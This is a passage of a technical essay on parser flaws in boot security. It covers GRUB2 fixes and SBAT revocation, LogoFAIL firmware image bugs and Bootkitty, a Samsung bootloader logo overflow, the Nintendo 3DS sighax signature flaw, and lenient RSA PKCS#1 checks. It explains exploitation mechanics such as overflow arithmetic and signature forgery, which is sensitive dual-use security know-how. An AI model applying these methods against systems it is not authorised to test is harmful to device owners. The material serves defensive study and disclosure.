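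GRUB2's reviewers had fixed the same kind of error in 2020, in the symbolic-link code for SquashFS and ext2, and had added functions for safe arithmetic. Five years later, the symbolic-link code for UFS, ReiserFS, JFS and RomFS still did not use those functions. Barebox had symbolic-link overflows in its SquashFS and ext4 code, similar to those GRUB2 had fixed. Evidently, when one parser is fixed, similar parsers and other projects' copies keep the error unless someone looks for it there. An AI assistant seems well suited to this search, since the pattern is known and a person can check each match fairly quickly.

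Copilot's contribution is harder to judge because Microsoft does not say which of the 20 flaws Copilot found. Microsoft, which sells the product, estimates that it saved about a week of work. One exploitable flaw in five suggestions is a reasonable yield for a first pass, but only because people checked the suggestions. Microsoft says attackers could use the GRUB2 flaws to bypass Secure Boot, but would probably need physical access to the device to exploit those in U-Boot and barebox.

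### GRUB2's later rounds of fixes

Maintainers have continued to fix GRUB2 flaws in batches. The first large batch after BootHole contained 117 patches and eight CVE numbers, according to Daniel Kiper's announcement, which Haxby forwarded in *Multiple GRUB2 vulnerabilities* (2021). The table below sorts those eight flaws and later ones by the input GRUB2 was reading. It draws on the work by Microsoft and by Wang and colleagues, as well as GCVE's *Moderate* (2025), SUSE's *Security update for grub2* (2025) and GCVE's *CVE-2025-61661* (2025).

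| What GRUB2 was reading | March 2021 | Later flaws, to 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands, options and menu text | Variables in a command line; short options; quotation marks in menu entries | – | Text typed at the keyboard |
| File systems | – | NTFS (two flaws) | Seven file systems (eight flaws) |
| Pictures and fonts | – | Pictures (three flaws); fonts | JPEG pictures |
| Translated messages | – | – | gettext data |
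| Network packets | – | IP and HTTP (two flaws) | – |
| USB device data | Device descriptions | – | Text strings (November) |
| Not a parser fault | Two commands left available under Secure Boot; a module unloaded while in use; a missing kernel check | Loading of files that are not kernels | A memory-reading command left enabled; a timing leak; a missing check for failed allocation; a disk left unlocked; errors in closing files and removing commands (November) |

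Many of the 117 patches in the March 2021 round fixed code for JPEG images, compressed data and several file systems. The column for that round omits images and file systems because the maintainers assigned CVE numbers only to the most severe flaws.

Half of the eight numbered flaws in March 2021 were not parsing errors. One was that GRUB2 still accepted the `acpi` command under Secure Boot. An attacker with administrator rights could add a line to grub.cfg that loaded a small table of hardware instructions. When the kernel ran these instructions, they switched off its restrictions on unsigned code. As in the earlier HPE case, GRUB2 read the file correctly and ran the command in it.

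CVE-2025-4382, the unlocked-disk flaw, resembles BootHole more closely. Some machines let GRUB2 unlock an encrypted disk automatically with a key from a security chip. As Daniel Kiper explains in his announcement of the fix, an attacker with physical access could damage the file system so that GRUB2 no longer recognised it. GRUB2 then opened a rescue prompt with the disk still unlocked and the key in memory. It had detected the bad data correctly, as the lexer did with BootHole's long word, but handled the error unsafely. A device that reads signed policies will also need a carefully designed response to a policy that fails to parse.

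### Revoking by generation number

Each serious round of fixes brings back the problem of old, signed copies. Developers introduced Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT) to deal with it. Each boot program carries a signed list of its components and their generation numbers, and shim compares these with the minimums stored on the machine.

If GRUB2's developers fix a serious flaw and raise its generation from 4 to 5, every distribution's repaired build carries the entry "grub,5". Once an update raises the machine's minimum to 5, shim blocks any GRUB2 with a lower number, whichever distribution built it, so one short entry replaces a separate hash for every build.

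The generation number that shim checks is separate from GRUB2's version number. Debian added the early-2025 fixes to its older GRUB2 2.06 package and raised that package's generation to 5, so shim treats it as repaired even though newer versions exist.

The maintainers moved away from dbx gradually. In March 2021 they still needed a new dbx, and distributions had to re-sign shim, GRUB2 and the kernel. In early 2025 the maintainers raised the SBAT numbers and worked with manufacturers on new dbx entries. For CVE-2025-4382, Kiper announced that the maintainers would revoke only through SBAT. The new SBAT minimums still have to reach each machine, normally with an updated shim, and a vendor's shim may include exceptions for known older software.

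The scheme depends on shim, which has had vulnerabilities of its own, including six numbered CVE-2023-40546 to CVE-2023-40551. CVE-2023-40547 was a flaw in how shim fetched a boot program over HTTP. Shim reserved memory according to the length stated in the server's response, then copied in the content, which could be longer. Someone who controlled the network traffic could use this to take over the machine.

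SBAT also requires shim to parse the component list, which is comma-separated text. The format is very simple, and shim's developers have a fuzzer for their code that reads such text. There is still a small weakness, because shim stores each generation number in 16 bits. A minimum of 65,538 would wrap round to 2 and let very old copies of GRUB2 through.

### An AI-assisted report that maintainers rejected

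A June 2026 report to the shim and GRUB2 developers disclosed that weakness and combined it with three other findings into a supposed way around Secure Boot. The reporter used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to draft the text and suggest patches. He said he had checked every finding himself against the source code and in test programs.

The developers did not accept it. *AI slop "Combined chain advisory"* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces the discussion, in which nobody disputes the arithmetic. But Peter Jones of Red Hat, who wrote the BootHole fix, pointed out that an attacker who can set such a minimum must already be running code before the operating system starts, and so has already defeated Secure Boot. He raised similar objections to the other steps. Marco Benatto, also of Red Hat, agreed that the report did not describe a vulnerability in shim or GRUB2.

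The reporter tested each finding in a separate harness. This can show that a number wraps around, but not that an attacker could ever supply that number. Microsoft's researchers had the same problem with Copilot's suggestions, so they discarded four out of five before contacting anyone.

Benatto also noted that Secure Boot fixes can take longer than 14 days, the longest the Linux distributions' private mailing list will keep a flaw secret. Several organisations have to coordinate, and many builds of shim need review and a signature from Microsoft. If AI tools find many more real flaws, reviewing and signing the fixes may become the bottleneck.

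### What the bug counts can show

These counts are fairly convincing evidence that BootHole was not an isolated case, because separate teams using different methods kept finding the same few errors in the same kinds of code. The counts are much weaker evidence about which bootloader is safest or whether bootloaders are getting worse.

One reason is that people find more flaws in code they examine more closely. Kiper wrote in 2021 that BootHole had encouraged many people to examine GRUB2 more closely, so reports could be expected to rise after 2020 even if the code had not changed. Wang and colleagues tested only open-source programs, and a closed bootloader such as Microsoft's may have few published flaws partly because fewer people can read its source code.

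The totals also depend on the counting method. Wang and colleagues found 33 GRUB2 vulnerabilities, while Glosner and Machiry's dataset has 74. Glosner and Machiry report a total of 3,658 vulnerabilities across all their bootloaders, but they found many of these by searching developers' change notes for keywords, which can pick up ordinary bugs. They are also inconsistent about whether the total includes the 1,157 flaws with CVE numbers. The ranking of inputs differs too, with stored data the largest source in Wang's survey, while about half of the known flaws in Glosner and Machiry's test set fall under features available during boot.

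Wang's fuzzer found no flaws in shim or systemd-boot, which are both small and read few formats. This fits the idea that fewer parsers mean fewer flaws, but the fuzzer could only detect crashes and certain overflows. It would have missed flaws where two functions read the same file differently, as in the old shim flaw that ESET described.

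## Boot logos as an attack surface: LogoFAIL, 2023

Most PCs show a logo while they start, so their firmware contains parsers for image files. In December 2023 Binarly published details of 29 flaws in these parsers under the name LogoFAIL. On some machines, an attacker with administrator rights could replace the logo with a malformed image and take control of the boot process. Secure Boot did not prevent this, because the attacker changed none of the programs it checks.

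### The 2009 attack on Intel's firmware

*Attacking Intel® BIOS* (Wojtczuk and Tereshkin, 2009), presented at the Black Hat security conference, had demonstrated the idea 14 years earlier on an Intel desktop motherboard. The board accepted only signed firmware updates. Its firmware also locked the flash chip it was stored on early in every startup, so malicious software in the operating system couldn't write to the chip directly. An update program could only schedule an update, which the firmware installed during the next startup, before it set the lock.

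The two researchers therefore looked for outside data that the firmware read before setting the lock, and found it in the update file. An Intel tool let PC makers insert their own logo as a BMP image, which the update's signature did not cover. The code that read the image came from EDK, the open-source predecessor of EDK II, and contained an integer overflow.

For a simplified example of the overflow, suppose a program stores sizes in eight bits, which can hold at most 255, and uses one byte per pixel. A picture 16 pixels wide and 17 pixels high needs 272 bytes, but the product wraps round to 16, so the program reserves only 16 bytes. It then copies the picture row by row, using the original width and height, and writes 256 bytes past the end of the buffer.

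Intel's firmware had the same bug in a 32-bit size calculation that used four bytes per pixel. For a picture 65,536 pixels wide and 65,537 high, it reserved 256 kB and then tried to write more than 16 GB. Besides checking the multiplication for overflow, a logo parser could reject any picture larger than the screen.

Wojtczuk and Tereshkin used the overflow to run their own code while the flash chip was still unlocked, which let them install any firmware they chose. The attack required two restarts but no physical access. They acknowledged that the attack depended heavily on the exact firmware version and on the position of data in memory.

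Researchers at MITRE, a US non-profit, later treated the logo as one example of a wider problem. *Extreme Privilege Escalation on Windows 8/UEFI Systems* (Kallenberg, Kovah et al., 2014) lists three places where a firmware update can corrupt memory: when the firmware reassembles the update from fragments, when it reads the envelope around the contents, and when it reads unsigned contents. The researchers spent about a week on the UEFI reference code and found integer overflows in the reassembly and envelope code. Both pieces of code run before the signature check, so signing the whole update, including the logo, would not have protected them.

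### Six picture formats from three suppliers

PC makers mostly buy their firmware from three companies, AMI, Insyde and Phoenix, and then adapt it. Alex Matrosov of Binarly estimates in Dark Reading's *Critical 'LogoFAIL' Bugs Offer Secure Boot Bypass for Millions of PCs* that these three cover 95% of the market. A flaw in one supplier's parser can therefore appear in many brands of PC.

Binarly's *The Far-Reaching Consequences of LogoFAIL* (2023) reports that the number of parsers in firmware had grown significantly over the years. Insyde's firmware usually has six, for BMP, GIF, JPEG, PCX, PNG and TGA, each in its own module. Phoenix's usually reads BMP, GIF and JPEG. AMI's varies by customer. Dell's version reads only BMP, while Lenovo's also reads PNG, JPEG and GIF.

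Firmware includes image parsers because some people want their own picture at start-up. *LogoFAIL* (Matrosov, Vasilenko and colleagues, 2023) mentions personal taste and company branding as reasons. These may explain support for JPEG and PNG, but hardly for PCX, a 1980s format that almost nobody still used. Binarly's team had trouble finding enough PCX files to test with until they found 1,700 in a collection on the Internet Archive. Insyde's customers were shipping a PCX parser in code that runs with full control of the machine.

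### Fuzzing the parsers

Binarly did not have the suppliers' source code, so its researchers worked from the compiled firmware. They found the picture-reading functions and traced backwards from each one to see where its data came from. They then wrote a *harness* for each parser, a small program that sets up the few firmware services the parser needs, passes it a picture and checks for a crash. The harness ran the parser in an emulator, and a fuzzer supplied altered pictures.

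The first crashes came within seconds, and there were soon hundreds, too many to examine by hand, so the team extended its own analysis software to group them by cause. Binarly's *Finding LogoFAIL* (2023) reports 29 separate causes and classifies 15 as exploitable, meaning an attacker could probably use them to run code. The table shows the number of causes for each parser, with the exploitable ones in brackets.

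| Format | Insyde | AMI | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMP | 3 (2) | 1 (0) | 3 (1) |
| GIF | 4 (2) | 2 (2) | 2 (1) |
| JPEG | 3 (0) | 3 (2) | no result listed |
| PNG | 0 | 6 (4) | – |
| PCX | 1 (0) | – | – |
| TGA | 1 (1) | – | – |
| All formats | 12 (5) | 12 (8) | 5 (2) |

Binarly also rates the severity of each of the 24 flaws in Insyde's and AMI's code. Fourteen let an attacker corrupt memory and score 8.2, the same as BootHole. Five are out-of-bounds reads, three disclose the contents of memory, and two are null-pointer errors.

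These are ordinary bugs in which the parser uses a number from the file without checking it. AMI's PNG parser doubles the picture's width to calculate how much memory to reserve, and for a very large width the result wraps round to a small number, much as in 2009. Insyde's BMP parser finds the last row of a picture by subtracting one from its height, so if the height is zero, it starts writing before the beginning of the buffer. Pagani, Matrosov and colleagues explain in *LogoFAIL* that AMI's JPEG parser has room for four decompression tables but does not check how many the file contains.

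Binarly inferred that neither the suppliers nor the PC makers had ever tested these parsers. The inference is strong, since some of the parsers crashed even on ordinary pictures from the internet. The one parser without a flaw, Insyde's for PNG, came from an open-source project, and Binarly thinks the project's users had probably already tested it well. A supplier that needs a parser would therefore do better to adopt a widely used one than to write its own, provided it keeps up with later fixes.

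### Running code on a fully checked machine

To show that the flaws mattered, Pagani and colleagues built a working attack that exploited AMI's PNG parser on a Lenovo desktop PC with firmware from June 2023. Secure Boot and Intel Boot Guard, a hardware check on the firmware, were both on. The researchers started in Windows with administrator rights, stored a malformed picture and restarted the machine. Their code then ran in the firmware as it started its drivers, before Windows loaded. The code displayed a message and created a file on the Windows disk.

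LogoFAIL showed that an attacker with administrator rights could take control of the firmware without touching the hardware or altering any program. The attack is also hard for security software to detect, because many tools look for tampering by comparing hashes of firmware and bootloaders with known good values, and the attack doesn't change those hashes. BootHole was somewhat easier to spot, because an attacker often had to add an old copy of GRUB2 to the machine.

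It was still one attack on one model, and it took considerable work because the team had no debugger and had to develop a new technique for controlling the firmware's memory. Binarly's count of 15 exploitable flaws is therefore partly expert judgement, though reasonable given how few memory protections firmware has.

### Where the logo is stored and what checks it

Secure Boot checks only programs, so it does not cover the logo. Intel Boot Guard runs earlier and checks the firmware's flash chip against the PC manufacturer's key, but only in the regions the manufacturer chose to include. Whether anything protects the logo therefore depends on where the manufacturer stored it.

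| Where the firmware finds the logo | What an attacker needs to replace it |
|---|---|
| A region of the flash chip that Boot Guard covers | The manufacturer's signing key |
| A region of the flash chip that Boot Guard does not cover | An update tool that accepts a new logo, or physical access and a chip programmer |
| A file on the EFI System Partition, at a fixed place or at one named in a firmware setting | Administrator rights |
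| A firmware setting that contains the picture itself | Administrator rights |

An attacker with the manufacturer's signing key would not bother with the logo, since he could add his own code to the firmware directly.

Manufacturers usually keep the standard logo in the flash chip, often in a signed region. The problem began when they let customers supply their own logos. Customers can't sign with the manufacturer's key, so these logos had to be stored outside any signed region. Some Lenovo machines, for example, read the custom logo from a file on the EFI System Partition and keep its checksum in a firmware setting. The checksum detects accidental damage, but an attacker who can replace the logo can also calculate and store a new checksum.

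Signed policies for AI chips could have the same gap. If a signed policy has the chip read a second file or a value stored on the device, the signature covers the instruction but not the data the chip reads. The signature would still be valid if that data were changed.

### Vulnerable parsers and exploitable machines

Many machines contain a parser vulnerable to LogoFAIL, but far fewer let an attacker give that parser an image. csamuel (2023), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, made this point in *Just about every Windows and Linux device vulnerable to new LogoFAIL firmware*, objecting to news reports that described LogoFAIL as a threat to nearly every PC. Binarly's own figures support the distinction.

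| Manufacturer | Devices checked | Vulnerable parser | Exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 5,382 | 4,225 | 0 |
| HP | 3,312 | 940 | 0 |
| Acer | 2,218 | 614 | 139 |
| Lenovo | 1,707 | 421 | 241 |
| Dell | 1,420 | 526 | 0 |
| Gigabyte | 1,329 | 1,273 | 0 |
| MSI | 614 | 612 | 0 |
| Fujitsu | 549 | 347 | 0 |
| Intel | 132 | 72 | 51 |
| Samsung | 46 | 10 | 0 |
| All ten | 16,709 | 9,040 | 431 |

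More than half of the devices had a vulnerable parser, but fewer than 5% of those were exploitable. All 431 exploitable devices came from Lenovo, Acer and Intel, which let users change the logo by placing a file on the disk and editing firmware settings.

Dell is the clearest example of a manufacturer whose machines were not exploitable. It offered no way to change the logo, and on the Dell firmware that Binarly examined, Boot Guard covered the region containing the logo, so even someone with a chip programmer could not have replaced it undetected.

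The zeros for the other six manufacturers are less reassuring. Binarly counted a device as exploitable if an attacker could use one of the manufacturer's logo features, and Dell is the only manufacturer for which it explains in detail why an attacker could not. Where Boot Guard does not cover the logo, an attacker with physical access could still replace it. As csamuel noted, counting such attacks could lengthen the list considerably.

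A parser that no attacker can reach today may also become reachable later, for example if a manufacturer adds a logo feature in an update without knowing that the parser behind it was never safe. This is why Binarly wanted Dell to repair its parsers too. Leaving unused parsers in place behind a single barrier would be wrong, because removing them takes little work.

### Fixes that arrived late or incomplete

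Binarly reported the flaws on July 7, 2023, and published the details on December 6, after working with the suppliers to prepare. The US coordination centre CERT/CC handled contact between the companies. Its public record lists one CVE number for each supplier: CVE-2023-39539 for AMI, CVE-2023-40238 for Insyde and CVE-2023-5058 for Phoenix.

Two of the suppliers at first failed to recognise the problem in their own products. AMI told CERT/CC that it was not affected, then changed its answer after a researcher sent another picture that reproduced the fault. Phoenix could not reproduce the fault in its basic firmware, but later found the flaws in extensions it had helped customers build.

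Binarly's *Blind Trust and Broken Fixes* (2024), a follow-up six months after LogoFAIL was published, found that only Phoenix had a proper fix ready on the day of disclosure. AMI and Insyde had mostly repaired their code by June 2024, but each PC maker still had to deliver the repairs to each of its models. Almost every device Binarly examined still had a few of the flaws.

Binarly blames much of this on the CVE numbers. AMI and Insyde each used one number for several flaws, and some PC makers fixed the flaw they associated with that number and missed the rest. Fixing one of AMI's GIF flaws required only a check on an array index, but many business PCs still lacked it. Owners could not easily tell, because the release notes for all the updates Binarly reviewed listed LogoFAIL as fixed.

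Binarly sells software that detects such gaps, so it has an interest in showing that release notes are unreliable. But its complaint about the numbering is easy to verify, since CERT/CC's record lists three numbers, while Binarly had found 29 causes.

Binarly had suggested that manufacturers lock the logo as a quicker, emergency measure, which would have kept attackers away from all the parsers at once. All the affected manufacturers kept the cosmetic option and accepted months of exposure, even though a locked logo would have inconvenienced very few customers.

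### The Bootkitty exploit and the state of fixes

In November 2024 ESET described Bootkitty, the first known UEFI bootkit for Linux. A *bootkit* is malicious software that loads before the operating system. According to Security Affairs' report on ESET's analysis, Bootkitty's makers signed it with their own certificate, so it could not run under Secure Boot unless someone had first installed that certificate.

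A server with Bootkitty's files also held a 16 MB picture named after LogoFAIL. Binarly's *LogoFAIL Exploited to Deploy Bootkitty, the first UEFI bootkit for Linux* (2024) explains that the picture used a flaw in Insyde's BMP parser to add the bootkit's certificate to shim's allow list. Shim would then accept the bootkit as properly signed, even though its signature check was working correctly.

Insyde's fix stops this picture from working. Binarly searched its firmware collection for machines that matched the exploit and found that it was aimed at Lenovo devices. Newer, fixed firmware was available for most of them, but the latest firmware for ten models was still vulnerable. The exploit would probably work on those ten, but Binarly only matched code in the firmware files and did not test each model.

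A December 2 update to ESET's *Bootkitty* (2024) reports that the bootkit's makers were students in a South Korean security training programme who had planned to present the project at a conference. These accounts show no sign that criminals used the bootkit. Still, the students had built a working LogoFAIL exploit within a year of the disclosure, so the difficulty that Binarly's team described was not much of a barrier.

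*Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026) draws on 80,000 UEFI firmware images spanning more than ten years. The average number of vulnerabilities per image is falling, but 98% of the firmware released in 2025 still has at least one high-severity vulnerability. That figure covers all kinds of flaw, so it does not show how many machines still have the LogoFAIL ones. About a quarter of the devices in the collection had received no new firmware for two years, so any LogoFAIL flaws left in them are likely to remain.

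### A logo flaw in Samsung phones

Phones have the same problem. In *When Samsung meets MediaTek* (Rossi Bellom, Neveu and Viala, 2024), researchers at the French security company Quarkslab studied Samsung phones with MediaTek processors, mainly the Galaxy A22. The bootloader on these phones is Little Kernel, an open-source program to which Samsung added a JPEG parser for logos and error messages. The researchers found a buffer overflow that occurs before the parser starts.

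The bootloader reserves a 1 MB buffer for a picture and calls a function to copy the file into it. That function accepts a maximum size but treats zero as "no limit", and Samsung's code passed zero. A file larger than 1 MB therefore overflowed the buffer (CVE-2024-20832). As with BootHole, the code on the two sides of an interface was written with different assumptions.

The pictures are stored in a separate partition that is signed, unlike custom logos on PCs, but the bootloader never checks the signature during start-up. Memory protections were also missing, and the researchers ran their own code in the bootloader and turned off its check on Android. The change would survive a factory reset. They identified five affected models, the A14, A15, A22, A32 and A34, and expected there were more.

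An attacker also needs a way to write to the logo partition. High privileges in Android are enough, but the researchers found another route through Odin, Samsung's system for installing software over USB (CVE-2024-20865). Odin required a signature only for partitions on a built-in list. The list omitted six partitions, including two that describe the layout of the phone's storage, and the researchers used these omissions to replace the logos without a valid signature.

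Quarkslab's *Attacking the Samsung Galaxy A Boot Chain* reports that the logo flaw did not by itself expose the encryption keys in the phone's most protected area. The team needed two more flaws, in a separate program with higher privileges, to read the keys. That separation limited the damage from a bad parser. The PC firmware in Binarly's demonstration did not limit the damage this way. Odin's list would have been safer if it had refused unrecognised partitions by default.

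## A signature check that was itself a faulty parser: the Nintendo 3DS boot ROM

The Nintendo 3DS, a handheld games console from 2011, had a fault in the signature check itself, unlike BootHole and LogoFAIL, where the signature checks worked and the faults were in code that read other data. The console's first boot program had to parse a signature to check it, and its parser was so lenient that it could accept firmware Nintendo had never signed. Researchers call this flaw sighax. Nintendo could not repair it in consoles it had already sold, because the program is in read-only memory (ROM), which cannot be changed after the chip leaves the factory.

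*Attacking the Nintendo 3DS Boot ROMs* (Scire, Mears and colleagues, 2018) describes how the console starts. One group of processors runs the operating system and games, and a separate security processor controls access to files and encryption keys. At power-on, the security processor runs a boot ROM called Boot9, which contains Nintendo's public keys. Boot9 reads a firmware header from storage, checks the header's signature, loads up to four sections of firmware and starts them. The signature covers only the header, but the header contains a SHA-256 hash of each section, so nobody can change a section without also changing the header. Scire and colleagues call this process simple and robust in concept, but the code that checked the signature contained errors.

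### What an RSA signature contains

The 3DS uses RSA signatures with 2,048-bit keys. An RSA public key consists of two numbers, a modulus *n* and an exponent *e*. To check a signature *s*, a program raises *s* to the power *e*, divides by *n* and keeps the remainder, which it writes out as a block of 256 bytes. Only someone with the private key can calculate the signature that produces a chosen block. Anyone else can try random signatures, but the resulting blocks will look random too.

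A standard called PKCS#1 v1.5 specifies what a correct block looks like. With SHA-256 as the hash, it has these parts:

| Bytes (hexadecimal) | Meaning | Number of bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 00 01 | Start of the block, and block type 01, for signatures | 2 |
| FF FF … FF | Padding | 202 |
| 00 | End of the padding | 1 |
| 30 31 30 0D | ASN.1: start of two nested sequences | 4 |
| 06 09 60 86 48 01 65 03 04 02 01 05 00 | ASN.1: name of the hash function, and an empty parameter | 13 |
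| 04 20 | ASN.1: tag and length of the hash | 2 |
| (varies) | The SHA-256 hash of the signed data | 32 |

The three ASN.1 rows add up to 19 bytes, which encode nested items. The first two bytes, 30 31, begin a sequence of 49 bytes that runs to the end of the block. Next, 30 0D begins an inner sequence of 13 bytes, which contains the identifier for SHA-256 (06 09 and the nine bytes after it) and an empty parameter (05 00). Finally, 04 20 introduces the 32-byte hash.

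The block has to name the hash function so that nobody can pass the hash off as the output of a weaker one. *Why the exponent 3 error happened* (Finney, 2006) suggests that the designers used ASN.1 because it already had a numbering system for algorithms. For a given hash function and key size, however, only the hash varies, so on the 3DS 224 of the block's 256 bytes are the same for every correct signature.

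### Parsing the block or rebuilding it

*RFC 8017* (Moriarty, 2016), the current text of the standard, defines a check that involves no parsing. The program hashes the data, builds the block that a correct signature would produce, and compares it with the block it calculated from the signature. The signature is invalid if any byte differs.

The standard also mentions an alternative: decode the block, extract the hash and compare only the hashes. This takes less working memory, because the program stores two 32-byte hashes instead of two 256-byte blocks, but it takes more code. The standard doesn't specify the decoding, so programmers who choose this method must decide how strictly to check the other 224 bytes.

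Decoding the block saves only 448 bytes of memory, and a program can save most of that by comparing the block with fixed values piece by piece instead. It doesn't need a general ASN.1 encoder either, because it can store the ASN.1 bytes for each hash function in advance. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, does this, according to a comment in its code, a copy of which is kept in libreCMC.

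Decoding has one advantage, compatibility with signers who encode the ASN.1 differently. Version 1.5 of the standard originally allowed BER, a looser set of encoding rules, so a strict comparison could in theory reject a signature that was valid under the old text. Moriarty considers this unlikely to matter in practice. The empty parameter causes more trouble, because some signers leave it out. Kozyreva and Hoque (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5*, read the standard as requiring programs to accept both forms. A program can do this without decoding by building two blocks, one for each form, and accepting a match with either. Nintendo didn't have this problem, because it produced every signature that Boot9 was meant to accept and could have used a single encoding.

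### What Boot9 failed to check

Nintendo nevertheless wrote its own parser for the block. 3dbrew's *3DS System Flaws*, a list maintained by people who study the console, includes three errors in that parser.

- Boot9 accepted block type 02 as well as 01. Type 02 is for encrypted messages, and its padding can be any bytes other than zero, so the padding no longer had to be FF.
- The padding did not have to fill the space available. The ASN.1 and the hash could start earlier in the block, with unused bytes after them.
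- Boot9 did not check the ASN.1 lengths against the size of the block.

The third error is the most serious. Such a parser finds the hash by adding the ASN.1 lengths to its current position. In a correct block, it skips the 13 bytes of the inner sequence to reach the hash. If that length were 100 instead of 13, the parser would skip past the end of the block and read the hash from whatever memory came next.

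Boot9's working memory also contained the hash that Boot9 had just calculated from the firmware header. Suitable lengths in the block would make the parser read that value as the signed hash. Boot9 would then compare the calculated hash with itself and accept the signature. This would happen whatever the header contained, so one such signature would work for any firmware.

The first two errors mattered because they greatly increased the number of blocks that Boot9 would accept. Under a strict check, every byte has to be right, so someone without the private key has practically no chance of finding an acceptable block. Scire and colleagues explain that the lax padding rules greatly shortened the search for a usable signature. Using ordinary graphics processors and some rented computers, they found signatures that Boot9 accepted for every type of firmware and console.

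Ordinary testing would probably not have revealed these errors, because Boot9 accepted every genuine Nintendo signature and rejected nearly every damaged one. A tester would have needed to try blocks that were wrong in one specific way, such as a correct block with a single length changed.

Boot9 also checked the header too little after accepting the signature. The header specifies where in memory to load each section, and Boot9 refused only addresses in its own data regions. According to 3dbrew, even that check was faulty, because it tested only whether a section started or ended inside a forbidden region. Suppose addresses 100 to 200 are forbidden. A section from 90 to 210 passes this test, although it overwrites the whole region. The correct test is whether the two ranges overlap. Scire and colleagues conclude that the designers had implicitly trusted the signature check, and that a boot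 program needs strong internal protections in case the main one fails. A chip that reads a signed policy would likewise need to range-check the values inside, even when the signature is valid.

### The checks that Nintendo added later

The researcher known as derrek found the signature flaw in July 2015. He outlined it at a hacker conference in December 2016 but withheld the details others would have needed to use it. Boot9 hides half of its code early in each start-up, so other researchers could not simply read the parser.

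Scire and colleagues looked for the same parser elsewhere. The console's updatable firmware also checks RSA signatures, and its parser looked very similar to Boot9's but had strict padding checks. From the storage of lightly used consoles, they then pieced together fragments of the firmware that the factory had installed for testing and deleted before sale. The parser in that factory firmware lacked the padding checks and had the same flaw as Boot9's, though the two parsers were not identical.

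SciresM's slides, *sighax and boot9strap*, report that the factory firmware, version 0.13, was vulnerable, but that the first release firmware, 1.0.0 from January 2011, already had the checks. Nintendo had therefore strengthened this parser before the console went on sale, but after the design of Boot9 was final. In October 2014, researchers looked at the New 3DS, a model with a faster processor, and found exactly the same boot ROM. 3dbrew lists no hardware revision that fixes the flaw.

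SciresM concludes that Nintendo knew about the vulnerability when it made the New 3DS and chose not to fix it. The evidence supports the slightly weaker claim that Nintendo's programmers knew how to write the check. It doesn't show that they realised Boot9 lacked it, or that the people responsible for the New 3DS chip ever heard about the problem. The programmers may have added the padding checks as a general improvement. Reusing a working ROM is also the natural choice for a chip designer, because a new one needs testing and any mistake in it is permanent. Either way, Nintendo repaired one copy of a parser and kept manufacturing chips with the faulty copy, much as GRUB2's developers fixed symbolic links in some file systems and left the same error in others.

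Hiding the code probably delayed the flaw's discovery, but it also kept outside reviewers from finding it early enough for a new chip to fix it.

### The same mistake in other software

By the time Nintendo designed the 3DS, this kind of error was well known. At a cryptography conference in August 2006, Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that some programs accepted forged RSA signatures because they found the hash in the block without checking the bytes after it. Finney (2006) published notes on the talk in *Bleichenbacher's RSA signature forgery based on implementation error* so that other programmers could examine their own code.

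Bleichenbacher's attack works on keys with a very small exponent, such as 3. Checking a signature then means cubing it, and if a program ignores enough of the resulting block, someone without the private key can find a number whose cube has the right bytes wherever the program checks. A longer key makes this easier because the longer block has more room for ignored bytes. Nintendo's keys used the exponent 65,537, so the usual advice to avoid small exponents would not have protected the 3DS.

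The attack has returned several times, sometimes through a part of the block that earlier programs had already overlooked.

| Reported | Software | What the program failed to check |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Several, including Mozilla's NSS | Extra bytes after the hash |
| 2008 | Old versions of GnuTLS and OpenSSL | The parameter after the hash function's identifier |
| 2014 | NSS | The content of a short parameter; overflow in ASN.1 lengths |
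| 2016 | python-rsa | The value of the padding bytes |
| 2019 | axTLS | The first ten bytes; the hash function's identifier; lengths; extra bytes after the hash |
| 2019 | Openswan | The value of the padding bytes |
| 2019 | strongSwan | Extra bytes after the identifier and in the parameter |

NSS, the cryptographic library in Firefox, has twice left part of a signature unchecked. According to Mozilla's advisory, which Vulners reproduces, the 2006 flaw arose because NSS failed to account for extra data in the signature. Mozilla fixed that, but the library still used a general ASN.1 parser. ASN.1 allows a length field of many bytes, and ImperialViolet's *PKCS#1 signature validation* (2014), a blog post by a developer of Google's library BoringSSL, explains that the parser kept only the last four or eight of them. The earlier bytes could therefore contain anything, which again left part of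 the signature unchecked.

The post argues that a signature check should never have included an ASN.1 parser, and recommends building the expected block and comparing instead. Go had always done this, BoringSSL had recently switched, and NSS now did it too, building two versions to allow for the missing parameter. OpenSSL still parsed the block and accepted some unusual encodings, although nobody knew of a way to exploit them. In *Implement RSASSA-PKCS1-v1_5 as specified*, Benjamin later changed OpenSSL to encode and compare too, noting that the standard's procedure implies that only one encoding is legal.

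*A Decade After Bleichenbacher ’06, RSA Signature Forgery Still Works* (Chau, 2019) tested 15 open-source programs and libraries for the same problem, using symbolic execution to work out how each one used every part of the block. Six were too lenient, and four of those allowed practical forgery when the public exponent was small. The axTLS library ignored most of the ASN.1, perhaps because its developers thought it redundant, since certificates also name the hash function in a separate field. Like Boot9, axTLS also used the lengths in the block without checking them, and a false length could crash it.

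Chau gives two reasons why these parsers fail. ASN.1 is complicated, so programmers who need only a small part of it take shortcuts. Programmers also often want a general parser to recover what it can from damaged input, whereas a signature check should reject anything unexpected. His team fixed axTLS by replacing the parsing with a comparison.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The most recent examples are in node-forge, a JavaScript library that many web applications use. A 2022 flaw, described in Rapid7's *CVE-2022-24771*, let attackers forge signatures because the library loosely checked the ASN.1 that names the hash function. In November 2025, the CERT Coordination Center's *Forge JavaScript library impacted by a vulnerability in signature verification* reported another way to bypass signature checks with malformed ASN.1.

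More flaws followed in 2026. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *node-forge Signature Forgery Vulnerabilities in RSA-PKCS and ED25519 Implementations* (2026), the library accepted extra fields in the ASN.1 and did not enforce the minimum of eight padding bytes. Version 1.4.0, released in April, added both checks but counted fields only in the outer sequence. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, reports that this version still accepts extra bytes in the inner sequence, which is enough to forge signatures when the exponent is small. OSV's *CVE-2026-85393* (2026) says this flaw was published on September 3.

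JavaScript's memory safety didn't prevent these forgeries because none of them needs a memory error. Repairing the lenient parser one check at a time was also a weak approach, because comparing whole blocks would have closed the gaps of 2022, April 2026 and September 2026 together.

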